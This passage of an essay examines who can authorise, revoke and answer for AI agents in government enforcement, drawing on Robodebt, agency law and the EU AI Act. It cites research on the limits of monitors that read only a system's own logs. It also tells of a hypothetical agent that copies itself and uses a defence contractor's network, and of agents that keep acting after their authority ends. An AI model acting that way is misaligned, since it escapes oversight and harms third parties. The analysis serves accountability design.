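Blycha and colleagues point out that ordinary notice can't keep up with an agent that deals with many parties at machine speed. Their scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would register each agent and tie it to a legally responsible person. When that person withdraws the agent's authority, the registry records the change and the scheme notifies the software of everyone the agent deals with, which then refuses the agent. The contracts between the parties can provide that this notification counts as notice. They can also set out who bears any loss between the time the authority ended and the time the agent actually stopped, both of which the scheme records.

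This would probably work between companies that have signed up, because they can agree on what counts as notice. It does less for outsiders. Blycha and colleagues accept that a registry entry would bind outsiders only under legislation to that effect. They designed the scheme they recommend and leave testing it in practice to future work.

The department can't rely on apparent authority against the claimant, because the rule protects people who relied on an appearance of authority, and she did not. If the system suspends her payment a minute after the head's order, the suspension has no authority behind it, however official the letter looks.

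Governments can escape the rule even when it would favour the citizen. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a US government insurer's local representatives told wheat farmers in Idaho that their crop qualified for cover, and drought then destroyed it. The regulations excluded most of the crop, and the Supreme Court held that the insurer did not have to pay. The court reasoned that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its representative has no authority. Under that approach, the payroll company would lose its $20,000, so a government that uses agents owes its suppliers a quick way to check an agent's authority.

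### Grants that nobody withdraws

Often nobody tries to end a grant of authority. Short-lived tokens help little, because software renews them automatically. A five-minute token is renewed 288 times a day, or about 105,000 times a year, without anybody asking whether the department still wants the work done.

The result is the ghost execution that Bucci and colleagues warn about. If the compliance system's job was to clear a backlog of old cases, and it finished in April, its tokens would not stop it from starting on new ones in May. Bucci and colleagues argue that a credential and the task it serves need separate lifecycles. A draft protocol called AAuth moves in this direction by treating the agent's "mission" as a separate object, although it does not yet let an agent pass on a narrower share of its authority. More simply, a department can have the server check, before each renewal, that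 an enquiry is still open or that a named officer has confirmed the task this month. As with other approvals, an officer with 60 monthly confirmations to click through may not read any.

The available figures mostly concern ordinary software keys. In a 2024 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the security company Astrix, only 20% of organisations had a formal process for withdrawing the keys that programs use to reach other services. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, reported in 2025 that 70% of the valid passwords and keys it had found in public code in 2022 still worked. Astrix and GitGuardian both sell products that address these problems. Still, owners have a strong reason to cancel a leaked key, so keys that are merely forgotten are unlikely to be cancelled more often.

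Agents add to the problem because they can keep working after the person who started them has logged out. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for clear policies on whether an agent's credentials should expire, transfer to someone else or need fresh authorisation when the agent keeps running after the session that authorised it ends. Their report, the companion on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities, leaves the choice to each organisation.

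Whether an agent's credentials should end or pass to someone else depends on whose authority the agent was using. If a benefits officer starts an agent to tidy her own files, its credentials should end soon after she logs out. An agent that acts for the department can pass to her successor. If the officer used her own judgement to decide which claimants the agent should look into, her successor should make that decision again.

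### When the principal can no longer decide

Sometimes the person who granted the authority has died or is too ill to withdraw it. Under English common law, a principal's death ends an agent's actual authority at once, even if the agent hasn't heard. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, it ends only when the agent has notice of the death. Neither rule was written with software in mind. It is unclear, for example, whether a software agent has notice if an email about the funeral sits unread in an inbox it has permission to search.

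An agent can be liable for continuing to act after its authority has ended, even if it doesn't know that it has ended. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors defended a lawsuit for a client without knowing that he had become insane. The English Court of Appeal made them pay the other side's costs because they had in effect vouched for an authority that no longer existed. A program can't pay costs, so a court that followed this reasoning would have to order whoever runs it to pay.

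Bucci and colleagues want systems to track "subject agency state", meaning how far the person behind a grant can still authorise, redirect or withdraw it. They distinguish five states, drawing on mental capacity law and research into interrupted work.

| State | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Normal | Follow the person's current instructions |
| Temporarily unavailable | Carry on within limits that the person set earlier |
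| Impaired | Do only what the person approved in advance for this situation, and hold any new instructions |
| Unresponsive | Act under a stand-in whom the person chose beforehand |
| Permanently incapacitated | Act under a legally appointed decision-maker, guided by the person's earlier wishes |

The states apply to every human in a delegation chain, not only the one at the top. Bucci and colleagues argue that incapacity is not a rare problem, since more than 55 million people in the United States are over 65. They also want a person's advance instructions to override anything that person says while impaired. Durable powers of attorney already allow for some of this because they stay valid after the person loses capacity. The new requirement is that software would have to determine which state applies at the moment it acts.

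The weak part of the proposal is that it would infer a person's state from signs such as responsiveness and changes in behaviour. Suppose one user in 1,000 is impaired, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everybody else. Among 100,000 users it would flag 95 impaired people and 999 others, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. A competent adult who started working nights, for example, could be flagged, and her own agent would stop taking her instructions. Bucci and colleagues concede that who should have the authority to make this judgement is an open legal question. It would be safer for a flag to trigger a telephone call to the user than a change in who controls the agent.

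### When the head leaves office

Public enforcement mostly avoids this difficulty, because the power belongs to an office. Britain's Interpretation Act 1978 lets whoever holds an office at the time use the powers that a statute gives to its holder, unless the statute shows a different intention. Australia's Acts Interpretation Act 1901 lets an office-holder delegate to whoever occupies a named position at the time. So if the welfare head retires on 15 April, the grant to the director will normally continue, because it was made in the name of the office. The new head can withdraw it, but doesn't have to sign it again.

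The software may treat the change differently. In the example, the head's key signed token 0, the first in the chain. If that key is on the retiring head's phone and the department cancels it on 15 April, every check on the chain fails and suspensions stop, although the legal grant is intact. If nobody cancels it, the former head can still sign grants in May that look valid. The first mistake is obvious within minutes, but the second may go unnoticed for years because nothing stops working.

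The department needs a key that belongs to the office, and a dated record of who could use it. On 15 April the department adds an end date for the old head and a start date for the new one. The ledger can then accept a grant signed on 10 January and refuse one that the old head signs on 20 May. Without the dates, a claimant who asks in June who authorised her suspension would learn which office approved the rule, but not which head.

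## Whether the named human can answer for the action

Suppose the department keeps a dated record of who held the office. In June the claimant learns who was head when the rule took effect, and writes to ask why her payment stopped. The name is useful to her only if the head owes her an explanation and can give one. Someone else, such as a court or a minister, must be able to impose a consequence if the explanation is bad. The head must also have known enough, and had enough power, to act differently. If all three conditions hold, the head is answerable for the suspension.

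A name in a log does not establish that the named person can answer for the action. That person might be the engineer who started the program, who can explain the software but had no say in the rule. It might be an officer who approved cases too fast to read them, or a secretary whom a deeming provision treats as having made decisions the secretary never saw. Answerability also differs from liability, because a department can compensate a claimant without anyone in it explaining the action.

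Knowledge has to include what a person ought to have found out. Otherwise any head would be safest never asking how the system works.

### How Robodebt created a debt

Robodebt, Australia's automated debt recovery scheme, ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set out how it worked when he approved a settlement of the victims' class action:

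1. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, took a person's income from tax office records and spread it evenly over a period, to get an assumed income for each fortnight.
2. It compared the assumed income with what the person had declared.
3. Where the comparison suggested an overpayment, it asked the person to explain the difference.
4. If the person did not supply enough information, it determined that there was a debt. It then collected the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

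In a hypothetical case, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully declaring no income. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 each, so she seems to have hidden $1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), she appears to owe $450 × 13 = $5,850, although she actually owes nothing.

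The law allowed the government to recover a benefit only from someone who had not been entitled to it, and entitlement depended on income in each fortnight. An annual average cannot show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight unless their pay was steady. According to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, officials seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other supporting information. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia declared that debt decisions based on averaging alone were not validly made. By then the government had admitted that it had no proper legal basis for them.

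Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government used income averaging to assert at least $1.763 billion of debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each, and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. An office had the power to recover debts, but averaging did not establish that a debt existed.

### What happened to the people in charge

Responsibility for the scheme was split. Human Services developed and ran it. The Department of Social Services administered the legislation and received legal advice in 2014 that the plan needed a change in the law. The Minister for Social Services put the proposal forward in 2015.

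Several bodies investigated individuals after a royal commission reported in July 2023. The Australian Public Service Commission (APSC) examined breaches of the public service's code of conduct and published the results in September 2024 in its *Statement by the Australian Public Service Commissioner*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) examined six people whom the royal commission had referred to it and published its findings in March 2026. The table covers the best-known people.

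| Person | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services in 2015 | No corrupt conduct (NACC) | None |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services when the scheme began | 12 breaches of the code, some for restarting averaging in 2017 when she knew or ought to have known that the debts might be wrong (APSC). No corrupt conduct (NACC) | No sanction possible, because she had left |
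| Renée Leon, head of Human Services in 2019 | 13 breaches, some for telling the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain" (APSC) | No sanction possible, because she had left |
| Mark Withnell, general manager at Human Services | Serious corrupt conduct: misled Social Services officials in 2015 about whether the scheme would use averaging (NACC) | No referral to prosecutors |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary at Social Services | Serious corrupt conduct: misled the Ombudsman in 2017 (NACC) | No referral to prosecutors |

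The APSC found that 12 people had breached the code a total of 97 times. Only four of them still worked in the public service, and one of those retired before the sanction took effect, so at most three received a formal penalty such as a fine or a demotion. Former staff who apply for public service work in the next five years must disclose the finding if asked. Careers suffered in other ways too. Campbell, for example, resigned from a senior defence post within weeks of the royal commission's report.

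Neither corruption finding led to a prosecution, because of how the investigators obtained their evidence. The NACC can force people to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against them. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) records that Withnell admitted rewriting the proposal to make it appear that there would be no averaging. Without that admission, a jury could have had a reasonable doubt. An inquiry with this power gets a fuller explanation, but it may have to give up punishment in exchange.

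The hearings were private, partly to protect possible prosecutions. Paul Begley objected in Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* that public hearings at the equivalent body in New South Wales had not prevented convictions. The investigators did publish a 445-page report, which gave the public an explanation eight to 11 years after the events.

Morrison's case depends on what he knew. The royal commission had referred him for knowingly allowing cabinet to be misled, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. The NACC blamed the departments for his failure to see that the advice was misleading, AAP's *Grossly disappointing* reported, and Morrison argued that ministers must be able to rely on what officials tell them. That is generally reasonable, since a minister cannot redo every department's legal work.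 But it also means that when an official deceives a minister, the minister may no longer be answerable, and the official may escape prosecution as well.

In 2021 Justice Murphy thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the victims added a claim for misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires an official to know that an act is unlawful or to be recklessly indifferent to whether it is. Justice Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026, so the claim never went to trial.

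The government will pay $475 million in compensation, on top of the refunded debts and about $112 million from the first settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments and mid-2028 as the expected start for people who want an individual assessment. The money comes from taxpayers, including the victims, and none of it from the officials.

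### Actions that nobody could foresee

Some philosophers would expect responsibility to be harder to assign for AI than for Robodebt, where the relevant facts could at least be known. Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), argued that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict everything it will do. He concluded that nobody meets the conditions for responsibility for some of its actions, and that society must either give up such machines or live with the gap.

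Robodebt was not such a machine, because anyone could have worked out the $5,850 example by hand. The welfare department's language model, which reads claimants' excuses, is much closer to being one, because nobody wrote down its narrow reading of "illness" or knew about it.

The obvious reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to run the machine. If you let a strange dog loose in a playground, you are to blame when it bites a child, even if nobody could have predicted which one. Not knowing what a system will do is a reason not to give it power over people's income.

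Matthias's defenders can answer that this makes people responsible only for taking unreasonable risks. Suppose the head tests the model on thousands of old cases, arranges quick appeals, and switches it on only after good results. The model then misreads one letter in a way no sensible test would have caught. Blaming the head for that error would be unfair because the head took proper care, but the claimant has still lost $1,240.

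That seems right about blame. But an office can have a duty to repair a mistake that was nobody's fault, just as employers pay for accidents they took care to prevent. The claimant would still lack an explanation, but the department can decide in advance not to use a model whose refusals it can't explain, so the gap is partly a choice it makes when it buys the model.

### The person nearest the machine

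The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite error, in which blame lands on someone who had little control. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is named after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a situation they did not understand.

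In March 2018 an Uber test car under computer control killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

It is hard to call Vasquez merely a scapegoat. Watching the road was her job, and if blame always passes to those higher up, people in her position have less reason to watch. Elish's argument still holds, because it is about how blame is shared and does not require the operator to be innocent. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one and had disabled the car's emergency braking while the computer drove. Experts already knew that people monitoring a machine stop paying attention. Vasquez can answer for using her phone,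 and Uber can answer for a safety plan that depended on one person paying unbroken attention for hours.

The objection has no force where the human could not have changed the result. For most of a year, staff in Australian aged care could not override an automated tool's results on older people's support packages, even when they believed the results were wrong, according to the member of parliament Kate Chaney in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and pressure from the Senate, the government allowed changes where a result is "clearly incorrect". Any assessor whom a family blamed before then was a crumple zone in Elish's sense.

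Robodebt's designers made recipients, not the department, responsible for catching errors. A recipient might need payslips from several years earlier to disprove the calculation, and those who couldn't find them got the debt. The APSC found that frontline staff had raised concerns and senior staff did not listen.

### Somebody who understands the system

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven think that design can prevent both problems. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

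The tracing condition requires more than a chain of delegation. In the welfare department every signature leads back to the head, but the condition is not met if the head thinks that the system stops only fraudsters. A simple test would be to ask the head, before they sign, to name three kinds of claimant whom the rule would treat wrongly, and to treat a head who cannot name any as not ready to sign.

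Large organisations divide up knowledge, which can make it difficult for one person to answer for an action. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. The lawyer knows the statute, the engineer knows the code, and the minister knows the budget, so perhaps no one understands the whole. Australia's unlawful job-seeker penalties arose in much this way.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that this is a reason to withhold the system until somebody understands it. They also allow the understanding to lie with more than one person. The APSC similarly held that a department's head need not know everything, but must organise the work so that the right people know and can speak. The commissioner wrote that "but I wasn't told" is no excuse, and criticised officials who sent messages such as "we need to discuss" to keep awkward facts out of the record.

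Robodebt poses a harder problem for the tracing condition. The NACC concluded that Withnell knew and intended that averaging would be central to the scheme. He had the understanding the condition requires, and he used it to mislead the officials who might have objected. Traceability made it possible to identify him years later, but it did not protect any recipients at the time.

### What EU law asks of the overseer

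The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that deploys the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell people that it is using such a system in decisions about them.

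These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The word "authority" in Article 26 is the most useful for answerability because it rules out an overseer who may watch but not intervene. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, go further and read Article 14 as requiring overseers with real authority to halt the system. On their reading, an agent that nobody has the power to stop breaches the Act even if it never misbehaves.

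One team's experience shows why a stop button is not enough. The team built agents that check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. An internal audit found that the agents had been applying a policy the company had replaced, and were demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. Nobody could match the logs of the agents' actions to individual customers' cases. An overseer with full power to halt the system would have had no reason to do so, because nothing looked wrong.

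The Act also says little about what happens to the overseer. Its fines fall on organisations, and each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities. This helps protect overseers from taking the blame for failures they had little control over, but it leaves any personal consequences to employment law and professional discipline, which in Australia could not be applied to people who had already left their jobs.

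The Act is also limited to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule, so Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act.

### When the operator blames the system

Companies have tried to avoid answering for their software by treating it as a separate party. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

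In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

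The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada binds no other court, and it concerned careless information, not a penalty. Its reasoning would still defeat a department's excuse that "the system did it". But the tribunal ordered the airline to pay without asking who had approved the chatbot or checked its answers, so Moffatt was compensated without anyone being identified who could explain the mistake.

The tribunal avoided a harder question by treating the chatbot as part of a website. An AI agent that plans its own steps looks more like an employee or a broker, so agency law, which governs people who act for others, seems the natural place to look. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds agency law more useful for identifying the problems than for solving them. In his example, an agent is told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. Agency law helps identify what needs settling,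 such as which methods are off limits, when the agent must report back, whether it may pass work on, and who pays for harm. The same questions apply to a system told to recover $50 million in overpayments.

The fit is poor in several places:

- The standard American definition, which Kolt quotes, requires the agent to agree to act for the principal. A program does not agree to anything in the ordinary sense, and cannot resign when it receives an improper order.
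- Principals keep human agents in line with pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. Kolt argues that these methods may fail with AI agents, whose decisions can be impossible to interpret and come at great speed and scale.
- A human agent who harms somebody is usually personally liable, alongside any employer. Software has no money and no job to lose, so the victim has one party to pursue where there used to be two.

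Kolt proposes new technical and legal infrastructure, with liability as one of its aims. The third mismatch matters most in public enforcement. A benefits officer who knows she may have to defend a suspension before a tribunal has a reason to hesitate. Replacing her with a program removes that reason unless somebody else may have to defend the suspension. Apparent authority doesn't solve this problem, since the claimant never relied on the agent.

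### Fixing the responsible party in advance

Two proposals from 2026 would settle in advance who answers if something goes wrong. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, discuss software teams whose AI agents write far more code than people can check. They define a "responsibility anchor" as a natural person or an institutional role with formal authority to accept or reject the risk that remains after testing. An agent can write a change and gather evidence for it, but it cannot be an anchor.

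Some changes need several anchors. If K is the set of anchors whose consent a change x requires, then:

Accept(x) = Accept₁(x) ∧ Accept₂(x) ∧ … for every anchor in K

One refusal is enough to hold back the change. Wang and Liu distinguish the network of people and agents who do the work from the network of people who accept its risks. To find who actually accepts the risks, they would compare the written rules, the technical permissions and what people do in practice. If these differ, nobody has valid authority to accept the change until the organisation resolves the conflict.

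For the welfare department, Wang and Liu's proposal would mean naming someone responsible for a decision where usually nobody is named. That person would have to sign a statement such as "I accept that about 5% of these suspensions will be wrong", and the claimant could ask them why. The proposal is a theory about software changes that Wang and Liu have not yet tested in the field, and enforcement would need it to cover rules as well as code.

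In the Robodebt case, K would contain both Human Services and Social Services. Social Services had advice that the scheme needed legislation, so it should have refused, and its refusal should have stopped the scheme. Withnell overcame that objection by telling its officials that there would be no averaging. The formula would have counted their consent as real. An anchor therefore needs independent access to what the system does, and its acceptance should lapse if the running system differs from the description it accepted.

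*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story told from the victim's side. A householder lets an AI agent speed up the home internet. The agent launches 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Months later the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. No company admits to running the agent that authorised this, and some of the others no longer exist.

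One proposal distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties every AI action to a human principal, much as anchoring does. "Thick" identification sorts AIs into lasting units with stable goals, so that the law can penalise the AIs themselves. The proposal would achieve both through the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. Every official act must carry the company's digital certificate. The owner gives the certificate to a managing AI, which can pass on narrower permissions. The company can own property and be sued. Its AI managers need money and computing power to pursue their goals, so the threat of damages should make them careful. The human owners would answer for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

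Unlike an anchor, an A-corp has money the victim can claim, but it may not have much. If an A-corp with $10,000 does $1 million of damage that its owner could not reasonably have prevented, the victim can recover only 1% of the loss, and Matthias's gap remains for the rest. The law would also not treat an act as the company's unless it had a certificate. If a rogue agent skipped the certificate, its victim would have no company to sue and would need another legal route to whoever ran the agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption will not be enough and discuss making A-corps mandatory.

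A-corps suit private commerce better than benefits enforcement. The department could hire one to match payroll records and sue it for sloppy work. But it could not make the company answerable for suspending the claimant's benefits, because the statute gives that power to the department head and a contract can't transfer it. The claimant would still need an official who accepted the risk of a wrong match and has the power to release her $1,240.

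## Who authorises the enforcement system's own rules and keys

The welfare statute gives an official the power to release the claimant's $1,240, but the payment ledger accepts that official's instructions because an engineer pasted a public key into a settings file and labelled it "head of department". Anyone who can edit that file can replace the key with someone else's, and every later check of signatures, limits and dates will still pass.

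The software's authority for one suspension runs back like this:

1. The system may suspend the payment because a rule allows it.
2. The rule applies because an administrator loaded it.
3. The administrator may load rules because the server's access list includes the administrator's key.
4. The key is on the list because whoever first set up the server put it there.

At the fourth step the software has nothing left to check. Philosophers call this a regress, because each answer needs another behind it. The chain can go on forever, run in a circle (the administrator's key authorises the list that authorises the key), or stop at something everybody takes as given, as computers do at the root of authority.

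The chain of authority in a legal system also ends somewhere. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that law rests on a "rule of recognition", a shared practice among officials of treating certain sources, such as acts of parliament, as law. No deeper rule makes that practice valid, but thousands of people take part in it, mostly in public, and nobody can change it overnight. A single contractor, however, might change an enforcement system's root key without anyone noticing until the next working day, or at all.

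A root key is legitimate only if the person who installed it was acting for an office that had the power to do so, and it stays legitimate only if someone outside the system can find out that the key is wrong and have it replaced.

### Two identical logs

Better monitoring of the system cannot always reveal a bad root. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove a limit on what any monitor can establish from a system's own records. Their subject is drift, which happens when an AI system stops pursuing the goal its principal set. They use four terms:

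- σ is the internal record, meaning everything the system can read, including its inputs, steps, outputs and logs.
- E is the world outside the record.
- δ(σ, E) is the amount of drift, with 0 for none.
- M is a monitor that reads only σ.

A perfect monitor would report "no drift" exactly when δ = 0, for every possible run. In Proposition 1, two possible runs, (σ, E) and (σ, E′), leave the same record σ, but the system has drifted only in the second. The monitor M receives σ both times, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of the runs. Adding more monitors does not help if they all read the same record.

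Their everyday example is a paper's list of references. An entry with authors, a title, a journal and a year looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, so a reader has to search the literature to find out.

The same argument applies to authority, although Li and colleagues do not extend it that far. Suppose the head signs the compliance system's grant on 10 January, either willingly or because a blackmailer is in the room. The key, fingerprint check, time and text are identical in both cases, so no program that reads only the log can judge both correctly. Li and colleagues warn that anyone who applies their result to a new question must first show that such a pair of cases can really occur. Here it can, because a signature does not record the signer's reasons.

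The proof is only a few lines long, and its conclusion is close to common sense. It is useful mainly because it makes a designer ask which fact matters and whether the record contains it. The proof does not apply when the record contains that fact. For example, a program can tell from the instruction alone that $1,240 is less than $2,000. The result also covers only monitors that never make a mistake. An imperfect monitor that flags any grant signed at 3 a.m. from a foreign hotel might still catch many coerced signatures, though it would miss others.

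Proposition 1 also does not show that a human has to supply the missing fact. A program could detect from the civil service register that the head resigned yesterday. Some alarm systems accept a second PIN that appears to work normally but silently calls for help. A signing device with that feature would produce a different record under duress, provided the blackmailer did not know about it. Li and colleagues accept that much checking can be automatic. They claim that human judgement cannot be eliminated because systems that serve human purposes need people or institutions to set and revise those purposes. This premise is reasonable, but Proposition 1 does not prove it.

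Outside evidence helps only if it distinguishes the two cases. If the blackmailer's accomplice maintains the register, the log and the register may still look the same in both cases, and the department needs a third source. The regress then continues with sources of evidence instead of keys.

Li and colleagues also estimate how far apart outside checks can be. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier steps were, and a whole stretch of steps must be correct with probability at least τ, the longest stretch is:

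L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

Suppose each monthly update to the department's rules has a 95% chance of preserving what the head approved. If the head accepts a 50% chance that every update since the last review did so, reviews can be 13 updates apart. For a 90% chance, the head must review the rules after every second update. The 95% figure is illustrative, and a department would have to measure its own.

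### Several signatures, separate offices

The most familiar way to protect a root key is to require several people to sign. With a threshold signature, at least k of n keyholders must sign to authorise a change. Similarly, at least three of seven appointed volunteers must attend a broadcast ceremony to unlock the root key that secures the internet's naming system. In February 2020, a safe that would not open delayed one of these ceremonies by several days.

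Suppose three officials hold keys to the welfare department's root, and any two of them together can change it. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each key, the chance of stealing at least two is about 0.03%. If each official is away 5% of the time, the department is unable to make a change 0.7% of the time, compared with 14% if all three had to sign.

These figures assume that the keyholders fail independently. If all three report to the same minister, one improper order can produce two signatures. Shared equipment causes the same problem. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several signatures. They had altered the web page that the signers used, so each signer saw a routine transfer and approved something else.

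Somebody also has to choose the keyholders. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, describe a system in which an AI agent can run only with a signed licence. They point out that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority, whatever the organisation chart shows, and suggest that a group of representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent hold it.

Another approach is to have one office write the rules, a second run the system and a third audit it, so that nobody can both change a rule and approve the result. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes a version for AI agents, with separate branches for setting a task's rules, carrying it out and judging the output. Ruan works for the foundation behind the platform that would run all three branches, and acknowledges that explaining why participants should accept the platform's rulings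 will take more theory.

Even if the welfare department formally separates these roles, a single system administrator with a login to all three offices' servers could rewrite the rule, run it and edit the audit log. Separation can also leave gaps, as it did between the lawyers and the policy staff behind Australia's job-seeker penalties. If the head appoints the auditor, an honest audit depends on the head's willingness to hear bad news.

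### Records that outsiders can recompute

A claimant who reads an audit report still has to trust the auditor. In *Trust Without Trusting* (first posted May 2026), Kroehl tries to remove that need by publishing enough data for anyone to repeat the check.

Kroehl is concerned with closed spaces, such as a marketplace that publishes its admission rules and then applies them out of sight. A named person is a poor guarantor, because people leave and lose their keys. A single blockchain can halt or split, and somebody can seize or shut down a single server. In Kroehl's design, the system signs each verdict on an agent's request, and anyone can recompute the verdict from the published rules and the agent's mandate. A second test decides when the shared convention deserves weight across a whole network. Anyone can download the data for this test, compare it with a hash stored on several blockchains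 and run a short program, which returns "yes" only if five conditions hold:

- 31 days have passed since the thresholds were fixed, with no valid public veto.
- At least 101 participants have passed a filter against fake identities.
- Those participants fall into at least four independent clusters, judged by who endorses whom.
- No participant has more than 10% of the voting weight.
- No cluster has more than 33%.

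One fraudster could fake a headcount, but would find it much harder to meet all five conditions at once.

The welfare department could publish its rule and coded entries for each day's suspensions, and a tribunal with access to the underlying cases could rerun the rule on every case. Kroehl's entries depend on a secret key. If the department destroys the key, nobody can link an entry to a person any more, which helps to reconcile a permanent record with privacy law.

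Recomputing would catch an official who suspended a personal enemy outside the rule, but not a mistyped wage, because the wrong number gives the same wrong answer every time. A suspension that the department never entered would be missing from the calculation, so it would go undetected unless claimants had receipts to compare with the published list.

Kroehl presents recomputation as a way to do without a trusted measurer, but this holds only for the arithmetic. The trust scores and the filter against fake identities come from a registry run by a single organisation, Kroehl's company MolTrust. If the registry recorded false data, everyone would recompute the same false result. The registry has only dozens of agents. The five-condition test works on a trial network, and two requirements for the full version, an identity-checked register of participants and storage on several blockchains, did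 not yet exist when Kroehl wrote. Even the full version would only show that an owner had broken the published rules, without removing the owner's authority.

### Checking the software that checks

All of this assumes that the program on the department's server is the one the department published. In *Frontier Questions 001*, a thread on the European Commission's Futurium forum, Shuqin Amberg asked who verifies the software that enforces rules on AI. Remy Wehrung replied in July 2026 that the code should be open, that the same input should always produce the same decision, and that outsiders should be able to prove which code is running.

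Two techniques help with that last requirement. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same program, byte for byte, so a changed program has a different hash. With hardware attestation, the processor signs a hash of the program it has loaded, and a remote auditor compares it with the hash of the program built from the published source.

Wehrung opposed creating a new profession to verify governance software, because someone would then have to verify the verifiers. He argued that ordinary methods for critical software should be enough. He is probably right about the part that compares a request with fixed limits, since that part is small and McCann's machine-checked theorems show how far mathematical proof can go. The same reasoning does not extend to a language model inside the system.

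Open code is safer only if somebody looks at it. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long, and traced the delay to a backdoor hidden in XZ Utils, a free compression program found on many servers. The contributor behind it had spent about two years earning the right to publish releases, and held valid credentials that the other maintainer had granted willingly.

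Someone who has checked the source code must still trust the tools and hardware beneath it. The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in a 1984 lecture that a compiler, the program that turns source code into a working program, can insert a backdoor that appears in nobody's source code. Attestation relies on the chip maker's key. Trusting a chip company at the last step is still better than trusting a department's contractor, because the chip company has little interest in one claimant's payment, and many other customers are watching it.

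### The Pentagon and Anthropic

So far there has been one principal to protect, but several parties have some claim over an enforcement system built on a purchased AI model. The deployer chose the system and may hold a legal power to act. The model's developer decides through training what the model will and won't do. The state makes the law for both, and the system's decisions affect the people it is used on.

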